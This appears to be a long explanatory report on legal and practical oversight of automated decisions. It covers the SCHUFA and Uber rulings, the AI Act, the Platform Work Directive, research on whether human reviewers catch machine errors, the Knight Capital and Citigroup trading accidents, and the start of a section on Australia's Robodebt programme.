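SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely each consumer is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors it used and their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could itself count as the decision.

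The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided in December, answered that it could. The court broke Article 22 into three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Software produced the score, and nobody disputed this.
3. *It must affect the person significantly.* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

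If a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, the agency's calculation of that score is itself a decision under Article 22, no matter who signs the refusal letter. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not decided anything. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. In 2025, the same court added in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

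The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. Article 22 still applies to the agency that produced a score if a loan officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score. Scoring can still be legal, but it needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated only the use of scores, not their creation.

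The court set no figure for "strongly". A bank's override rate would not settle the matter, because careful officers can have a low rate as well as inattentive ones. A court would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that problem in a case about four Uber drivers. Uber had permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes a two-stage process. Software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings.

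On paper, Uber's requirement that two employees agree before it closed an account was a more serious check than Cigna's, where one doctor could sign a whole batch. The Amsterdam District Court accepted it in March 2021. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the judge reasoned that the decision involved human intervention because both employees had to agree. The same court was stricter with Ola, a rival taxi platform, and ordered it to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

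On 4 April 2023 the appeal court ruled for three of the four drivers. As WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". It gave no examples or figures of cases in which staff had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently, and it did not explain how staff had influenced the decisions on these three drivers. The fourth driver lost this part of the case because he had attended an interview before Uber closed his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

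Considering the same procedure, the District Court was satisfied that two people made the decision, while the appeal court wanted evidence that they had contributed something to it and expected Uber to supply that evidence. It is sensible to put this burden on Uber, since a driver cannot know what someone in Kraków did with his file. But the interview shows only that someone at Uber had the opportunity to hear the driver's side, not whether the driver had committed fraud.

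The court also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrecy justified refusing the three drivers any information about its automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that across three judgments that day, the court largely granted the drivers' requests to learn how Uber's and Ola's algorithms worked. But in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed penalties of €584,000, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

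The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber nearly €825 million. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* says that the case included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Temporary blocks are easy to overlook when designing a review process because the review is supposed to come afterwards, but a driver earns nothing through the app in the meantime.

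A collective action from 2026 would extend Article 22 much further. In a document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks the ban when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the offer. If a court accepts these claims, Uber could hardly have staff approve every ride while the passenger waits. It would need an exception to the ban, with safeguards that let drivers challenge the results.

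### Tests of a real human decision

The guidelines and the two rulings suggest five things to look for. The right-hand column lists the kind of evidence Uber could not produce, though it is not a legal checklist.

| What the reviewer needs or does | Where the test comes from | Evidence an organisation could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Has authority to change the outcome | 2018 guidelines | Written powers, and cases in which reviewers used them |
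| Is competent to judge the case | 2018 guidelines | Training records and results on cases with known answers |
| Considers information beyond the software's output | 2018 guidelines | Logs of the records that each reviewer opened |
| Engages with this particular person | Uber | Interviews, messages, and reasons specific to the case |
| Has a real influence on the result | Uber and SCHUFA | Override rates, and comparison with reviewers who cannot see the software's proposal |

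By ProPublica's account, Cigna's medical directors would have done well on authority and competence but failed on information and engagement. Titles and qualifications are the easiest to document and probably the least informative. None of the sources sets a minimum review time or an acceptable override rate, and the Amsterdam court did not say that every decision requires an interview.

### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

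In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights campaigners, objects that it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision, which is probably the more important change in practice. Under the current wording, a regulator can object that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract when loan officers could do the job.

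National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) appeared in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise draft that apparently dropped those changes. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the package's two halves had "diverged sharply": there was a provisional deal on AI but none on data protection. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged, and the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" still applied.

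In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Except where such decisions use sensitive data, the Act allows them on wider grounds than EU law does, provided that people can learn of them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### What the AI Act asks of designers and users

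The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to whole systems. Its heaviest duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include recruiting and managing workers, scoring consumers' credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and pricing health insurance. Article 14 deals with human oversight and mainly concerns the *provider*, the company that develops the system. Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

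Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take.

The deployer must then follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers before it introduces such a system. An organisation that uses one to help make decisions about people must tell those people too.

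These are mostly forms of system-level control, and neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute. But it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and an on-screen warning might achieve that without changing anyone's behaviour. The article does not expressly require the provider to test whether ordinary staff, using the finished interface, catch the system's mistakes. If regulators interpret the word "effectively" strictly, it might come to require such testing.

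The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A fraud detector made up of dozens of such rules, or a list of approved procedures and diagnoses like Cigna's, could fall outside the Act even if it made the same decisions about the same people as an AI system. Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, so it covers these systems too.

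The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, records a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 and a vote in the European Parliament on 16 June. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system has to satisfy the GDPR but not these two articles.

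### Platform work and the use of both methods

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) combines the two methods more fully than either law. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, including the self-employed. Its main advantage over Article 22 is that its definitions include systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot avoid most of the duties by adding a person who confirms what the software proposes.

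At the level of the system, platforms must oversee the effects of their automated decisions and evaluate them with workers' representatives at least every two years. They must have enough staff with the competence and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

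The directive's protection from dismissal addresses the pressure that managers can put on reviewers, which the American clinician laws mostly do not cover. But the directive does not expressly ban milder pressure, such as a bonus for clearing cases quickly.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that the system makes or supports, and discuss it with a competent contact person. If the platform closes an account or withholds pay, it must give written reasons no later than the day this takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

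If a decision infringed someone's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". The platform also has two weeks to reply to a request for review. Read literally, these rules could allow a courier who requests a review on day ten to receive a timely reply on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the decision. National laws will have to resolve this mismatch.

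A more serious weakness is that the directive requires a "human being" to take the decision to close an account but does not define what taking a decision involves. Two people in Kraków who confirm everything the software flags might satisfy this requirement, unless courts apply something like the Amsterdam tests. Two years is also a long interval between formal evaluations. If a platform introduces a faulty update the week after one evaluation, the next might not be due for another 103 weeks, though the platform must still oversee the system in between.

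The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. They were still doing so on 27 April, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a survey by a network of employment lawyers. *From gig to guarantee*, an undated note from the law firm CMS, reports that Hungary had taken no steps. In Germany, unions, employers and researchers still disagreed about how to classify and regulate this work, according to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* expected uncertainty before the deadline over how states would implement the rules. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a national law puts it into effect, so a driver in a country that is late would still have to rely on the GDPR.

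### Green's case against relying on overseers

All these laws rest on the assumption that a suitable person, in the right conditions, can correct the machine. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this is usually false. He studied 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some require that their involvement be "meaningful". He found little reason in research on how people use algorithms to expect any of these to work. People often follow an algorithm's advice when it is bad and reject it when it is good, and explaining the algorithm's reasoning to them does not reliably help. Even a well-trained, fully authorised and attentive official may not know which recommendations are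 wrong.

Green also objects that oversight rules can *legitimise* a flawed system. When critics say that a tool is inaccurate or biased, the agency can answer that a human makes the final decision. This makes the tool acceptable without improving it, and exposes front-line staff to blame for its errors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret from the defendant. The court reasoned in part that judges could weigh the score against other information and disregard it. If judges cannot in practice tell when the score is wrong, this safeguard is much weaker than the court supposed.

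He proposes to move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review both justifications, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

Suppose a city wants to use software to score applications for housing support. It could give the same past cases to officials working alone, to the software alone, and to officials using the software, then compare their errors. If the software gets 100 cases wrong and officials using it correct only five, the city cannot claim that their review makes up for the software's faults. It would have to improve the software, find a better form of review, or leave the decision with officials.

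This standard is more demanding than Article 14's and better for public agencies, but it has practical problems. Officials who know they are in a trial may pay more attention than they will after a year of routine approvals, so the agency would need to repeat the test. Green is writing about governments, and banks and taxi platforms have no equivalent of democratic approval. A regulator who had to approve every system would soon have a backlog.

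### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested oversight in roughly this way. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a "generic" system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers then conducted interviews and held workshops with participants, policymakers and experts on fair AI.

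Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions.

A hypothetical example shows why it is a poor result if reviewers follow both systems equally often. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of recommendations from either system, and the biased system wrongly prefers a man in 20 of 100 cases. If they accept its wrong recommendations at the same rate as its sound ones, 14 of the 20 wrong ones go through. The reviewers stop the other six, but they also reject 24 of the 80 sound ones. In a company's records, a 30% override rate would look like vigorous oversight, even though the reviewers had shown no ability to detect the discrimination.

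The Commission's summaries describe overseers' behaviour differently. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the system was fair. Both statements can be true, since people can give equally little weight to good and bad advice, but they suggest different remedies. If reviewers defer too much, a company might hide the recommendation until they have formed a view, but that would not help applicants if reviewers mostly follow their own prejudices.

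The interviews also showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission's abstract of the study, which calls for guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer may therefore recognise an unfair recommendation and accept it anyway because she thinks her employer would want her to. More training in automation bias would not change that. This was an experiment and not a record of real loans or jobs, so the effects could differ in size in real workplaces, but the participants came from the professions that the AI Act expects to do the overseeing.

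### Review as a right to be heard

One reply to Green does not depend on reviewers being accurate. Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, separates three kinds of concern about algorithmic decisions. *Instrumental* concerns are about preventing errors and bias, *dignitary* concerns are about treating someone as an individual and not just as a bundle of data, and *justificatory* concerns are about whether the decision has reasons that are legitimate and open to challenge. Evidence that human reviewers miss errors is a strong argument against relying on them to address instrumental concerns, but a much weaker one against relying on them for the other two.

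The concern for dignity predates the current technology. When the Commission proposed a forerunner of Article 22 in 1990, it worried that large institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no way to influence the outcome. A driver accused of fraud has an interest in giving his side to someone who can understand it, even if that person then agrees with the software. He may know about a broken phone or a shared account that the software could not factor in, and he may reasonably resent losing his livelihood without a conversation. Courts let defendants speak for similar reasons, without first requiring proof that this makes verdicts more accurate.

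The dignity argument is weaker as a case for approving every decision, because a clerk who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds has not listened to the person affected. If dignity is the reason for involving a person, the process has to give the affected person reasons, a chance to answer them, and a reviewer who might be persuaded. A review on request can do this, and it takes far less time than approving thousands of uncontested decisions. For severe decisions, such as closing a driver's account, the hearing should normally come before the decision, because a later apology does not replace the income lost in the meantime.

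Review on request also depends on people appealing, and most do not, as American insurance has shown. Someone who never learns that software rejected her job application cannot ask a person to reconsider it. Even if everyone knew, separate reviews could miss a pattern of discrimination, as they could at the refund desk. Kaminski therefore favours both individual rights and regulation of the system as a whole. Green's objection still applies to an organisation that offers the hearing as proof that its software is fair, because even an attentive reviewer may not know that the score is biased.

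## Stock trading under limits set on the system

In stock trading, a person cannot review each decision, let alone hear the other side first. When a fund wants to buy 500,000 shares, its broker's software typically splits the purchase into many small orders and spreads them over time, because one huge order would push up the price. Traders call the original instruction the *parent order* and the small ones *child orders*. By 2010, fast trading software could place more than 1,000 orders a second, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, explained a new rule for brokers. If a clerk took five seconds to approve an order, a firm trading at that speed would need more than 5,000 clerks working at once.

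Someone watching with a stop button would also be too slow. The SEC gives the example of a faulty algorithm that keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the damage is:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

A person still approves the parent order. A trader chooses what to buy or sell, how much, and which algorithm will handle it, and then confirms the order. The software sets the timing, size and destination of each child order.

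### What the Market Access Rule requires

Only brokers and other members can send orders directly to an exchange. Before 2010, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without passing the orders through the broker's systems, a practice known as "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these trades, but might not know about them and could not stop them. Some brokers took the customer's word that it had suitable controls.

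The SEC ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that seem to repeat an earlier one or whose price or size looks like a mistake, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who wanted 2,000 shares at $2. The checks must be automatic and take place before the order leaves the firm. Because the broker has to reject these orders, a warning that a trader could click past would not be enough.

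Some firms asked to count only completed trades towards the limits. The SEC refused, because a fast algorithm can have thousands of orders waiting at an exchange before the first one goes through. It did allow firms to count waiting orders at less than their full value if a tested model showed that only some were likely to be completed. A broker may also split a customer's limit between exchanges, for example by allowing $200,000 of a $1 million limit on each of five, but may not move an unused amount from one exchange to another. This reduces the customer's trading capacity, but it means the broker never has to work out in a fraction of a second what is happening on the other exchanges.

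The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from an independent supplier, but may not rely on software that the customer built or runs, because the SEC said customers would then "in effect, police themselves". At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

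The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but leaves each firm to set its own limits. The SEC argued that no single model would suit every firm. That seems right, because a sensible limit for a large bank might never stop anything at a small broker. But a firm can have every required control and still set some limits so high that they are useless.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

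Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. It had been subject to most of the Market Access Rule for a year when a software fault made it buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

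Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, which had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program. After that, Power Peg would no longer have stopped when a parent order was complete, but this had no effect because nobody was using it.

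In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Its staff wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

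While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

| Step | What happened | System-level control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counting step and did not retest Power Peg | Testing |
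| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server, and no one else checked | Change control: no written procedure required a second person |
| 8:01 to 9:30 am, 1 August | An internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Monitoring: Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| From 9:30 am | The router kept buying and selling for customers whose orders were already complete | Limits: nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
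| Same period | Trades that matched no order piled up in an account with a $2 million limit | Limits: no link between positions and an automatic stop |
| Same period | Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from | Monitoring: the screen showed no limits and raised no alarms |
| Until about 10:15 am | Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading | Shutdown: no guidance on when to disconnect it |

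The emails are the most frustrating item on the list because staff had almost an hour and a half to read them. That was enough time for people to prevent the disaster if someone had been responsible for those messages. The emails concerned a different set of orders, which customers had placed for trading before the market opened, but the same missed server caused them.

The $2 million limit was also not enforced. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit on the account where they were building up, and no order was rejected. Knight knew how to enforce a limit automatically, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down when their losses passed a set level, but it had not done the same for the firm as a whole.

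Knight relied instead on people watching a screen called PMON, which showed positions only after the trades were made. Viewers had to know each limit from memory. The screen also lagged during heavy trading, when they most needed accurate figures.

The technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect the router, so they looked for the bug, as technicians usually do. In the process, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. If we assume for simplicity that the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

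### What the chief executive certified

The annual review and certification should have revealed these gaps in advance. In a review before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Their written description of the controls was still incomplete in the summer of 2012.

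Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks ran a weekend test and then accidentally kept using the test data to quote real prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could also send out bad orders with nothing to stop them.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate defective because the rule requires a statement that the controls do comply. It accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees, who had signed similar statements in a report to the chief executive, also believed this.

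Better wording would not have helped, because it would have made the certificate false. The chief executive relied on the eight employees, and the reviews behind their statements had never covered a fault in the router. Certification is supposed to make the most powerful person in the firm ask awkward questions, but it can become another nominal approval if subordinates offer only reassurance. Knight's case does not show how often this happens. When certification works, and a chief executive refuses to sign until someone fixes the router, there is no disaster and so no enforcement order that records it.

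### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many more controls than Knight did, and some of them worked. Two British regulators investigated its accident. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that large firms are financially sound. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on nearly all the facts.

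On a public holiday in Britain, when most European markets were open, a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to reduce the bank's resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of the index instead of the box for the value of the sale. Since one unit cost more than $7,600, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

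The trader then checked the total value in one field on the screen. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price, but the price feed was down and the system had used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the rest of the list. The system's hard blocks then removed the largest orders. A second pop-up showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK to confirm them.

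The orders went to Citigroup's electronic trading system, which passed most of them to an algorithm designed to sell gradually through the day. Further automatic controls suspended many of the orders after selling had begun. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen for another reason, expecting a positive exposure of about $1 billion, and saw a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader cancelled all the orders at 9:10, after several attempts. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, and it lost $48 million.

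Other staff were supposed to monitor the orders, but the team that normally did so was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As prices fell, the covering team called other desks and read the news to find out why. A third team received only eight of the 234 suspension alerts because its software had filtered out the rest. That team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

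### Why the regulators' figures differ

The notices and the FCA (2024) summary of the case count the blocked orders differently, but the figures are consistent when placed in order.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader in the second pop-up | 291 | $196 billion |
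| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA's notice says hard blocks stopped $248 billion, while its summary says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion. The larger figure includes the seven orders the trading system rejected because of missing data and closed markets.

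The FCA refers to "two hard blocks" and the PRA to 65 because they are counting different things. The FCA is counting types of limit. One stopped any order above $2 billion in a single share, and the other stopped any order for more than 200 million shares. The PRA is counting warnings in the pop-up, where 65 of the 711 were for hard blocks and the other 646 for soft ones. Neither regulator explains why there were 65 hard-block warnings for 58 blocked orders, but the numbers would match if seven of the orders broke both limits and so produced two warnings each.

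### A warning and a limit on the same order

Studies of oversight usually have to compare different people, tasks or companies, but at Citigroup the same trader met soft and hard blocks on the same basket within minutes. The 646 soft warnings stopped none of the basket, while the hard blocks stopped 56% of its value and would have done so whether or not the trader was paying attention.

The design of the first pop-up partly explains this. To read all 711 lines, the trader would have had to go through 40 screens of 18 lines each, but one click dismissed every soft warning. The most useful warning would have been the one about the whole basket, which had passed the soft limit of $100 million. According to the PRA, it was at the bottom of the list. It also gave no value for the basket, only a message that the system could not find one because market data was missing. The FCA criticised the design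 and noted that a good pop-up can make a trader pause and think.

The second pop-up was much better than the first because it showed a single total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader approved it anyway, and this approval, like the first, was nominal.

An earlier error on the same desk suggests why. In November 2020 another basket went wrong after a trader closed a warning about price limits. The trader said these pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. This looks like approval fatigue, although one trader's explanation is weak evidence. Citigroup's own auditors found that year that nobody monitored whether traders in Europe were overriding soft blocks appropriately, including in the system involved in the 2022 accident. Managers therefore could not tell whether the warnings changed traders' behaviour.

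The hard blocks also had faults. They let through 291 orders averaging about $670 million each, because the limit for a single share was $2 billion. London had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. London did have a hard block on any order larger than 95% of a share's usual daily trading, but it covered only orders that bypassed the algorithms. Either control would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

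A third control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and no one had reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended eight orders. Unlike a soft block, a hard block does not depend on the user's attention when the order is placed, but someone has to set its limit carefully beforehand and check later that the limit still makes sense.

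Staff or faulty software can also weaken a hard block without anyone noticing. The PRA found that, between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed the maximum size of a quote about 985 times without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. Of these changes, 31 were increases. In May 2021 a different Citigroup system sent an exchange more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second. Four months earlier, a bug had switched off the control that detected duplicate orders. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did. The bank had been testing its controls one system at a time, not following an order all the way from the trader's screen to the market.

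Soft blocks are still useful for orders that are unusual but may be right, provided the warnings are rare enough for people to read them. It therefore does not follow that firms should replace every warning with a hard block. Suppose the trader had typed one zero too many and created a basket of $580 million. A $4 billion limit would have let it through, since a trading desk sometimes has good reasons to sell that much. Only the $100 million soft limit could have caught the mistake. The comparison also comes from a single morning, which regulators investigated because the warnings had failed. It leaves out days when a trader reads a warning and cancels the order, because there is then no accident to investigate.

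Because a price feed was missing, Citigroup's system could not calculate the value of the basket, and it issued a warning that the trader could override. A safer design would refuse any order whose value it cannot calculate. This would have delayed some legitimate trades on a holiday morning, but that is much less harmful than an accidental sale of $1.4 billion.

### Who paid

In both cases, regulators penalised the company. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, censured it, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight was the only respondent, although the order discusses the chief executive's certificate at length. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

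The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

Both British regulators held Citigroup responsible even though a trader made the mistake, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. The PRA called the trader's mistake the immediate cause but held that the firm's controls should have stopped the basket. The FCA based its fine on the revenue earned since May 2013 by the desks that used the order-entry system. New York got its block on large baskets that month, so from then on Citigroup knew how to prevent this kind of accident.

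The firms also bore much of the cost directly. Knight's trading loss was 38 times its fine. But other investors had also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% during the 45 minutes, and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Some investors gained and others lost. Knight paid the SEC's fine to the US Treasury, so none of it compensated the investors who lost money.

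### Where trading limits do not carry over

Trading suits hard limits because software can calculate most of what matters before it places an order. It can multiply the number of shares by the price, add the result to the value of every other order, and compare the total with a limit in the same unit. This calculation can fail, as it did when Citigroup's price feed was missing, but everyone agrees on what the right answer is.

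A health insurer has no such number for wrongful denials. Its software can count denials, and a daily limit per doctor would have caught the Cigna doctor who signed 60,000 in a month. But the insurer could comply by spreading the denials over more doctors, and it could not tell from the count which ones were wrong. Whether a denial was wrong may depend on a record that nobody has opened, or on how the patient recovers over the next six months. The insurer would still need doctors to re-examine a sample of denials.

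Fairness is also hard to express as a limit on a single decision, because unfairness may show only across many decisions, as at the refund desk. If a bank's software refuses applicants from one district twice as often as those from another, an automatic alarm can prompt staff to check whether there is a good reason. If the bank instead used a hard block to force the two rates to match, it might refuse good applicants in one district and lend to people who cannot repay in the other.

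Stopping the software is also safer in trading than in health insurance. When a broker's software rejects an order, the customer usually still has the same money and shares as before and can soon send a corrected order. There are exceptions, such as when the software blocks one half of a bank's hedge and leaves the bank with the risk from the other half. In health insurance, waiting for approval of a nursing-home stay can harm the patient. The insurer would have to decide in advance what happens when its software stops. For instance, it could continue to pay until a doctor has reviewed the case.

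The largest difference may be in who loses money. Knight lost $460 million through its own error, which gives every other broker a strong reason to look for the same gap. When an insurer wrongly refuses a $350 blood test and the patient does not appeal, the insurer keeps the $350, so its managers have much less reason to look for the mistake. The SEC lets brokers choose their own limits, but a regulator who wanted such limits in insurance could not leave the numbers to the insurer.

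## Robodebt and the removal of case checks from Australian welfare

A government that wrongly demands money from its citizens gains from the error until it has to repay the money. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated programme, known as Robodebt, to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. It had no proper legal basis for most of these claims. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the programme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), covers the calculation of the debts and the warnings officials received.

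Robodebt involved the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, and the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and recovered overpayments.

### What officials did before 2015

Entitlement to income support in Australia depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Human Services, while employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. If they differed, a compliance officer reviewed the case:

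1. The officer looked through the file for an explanation.
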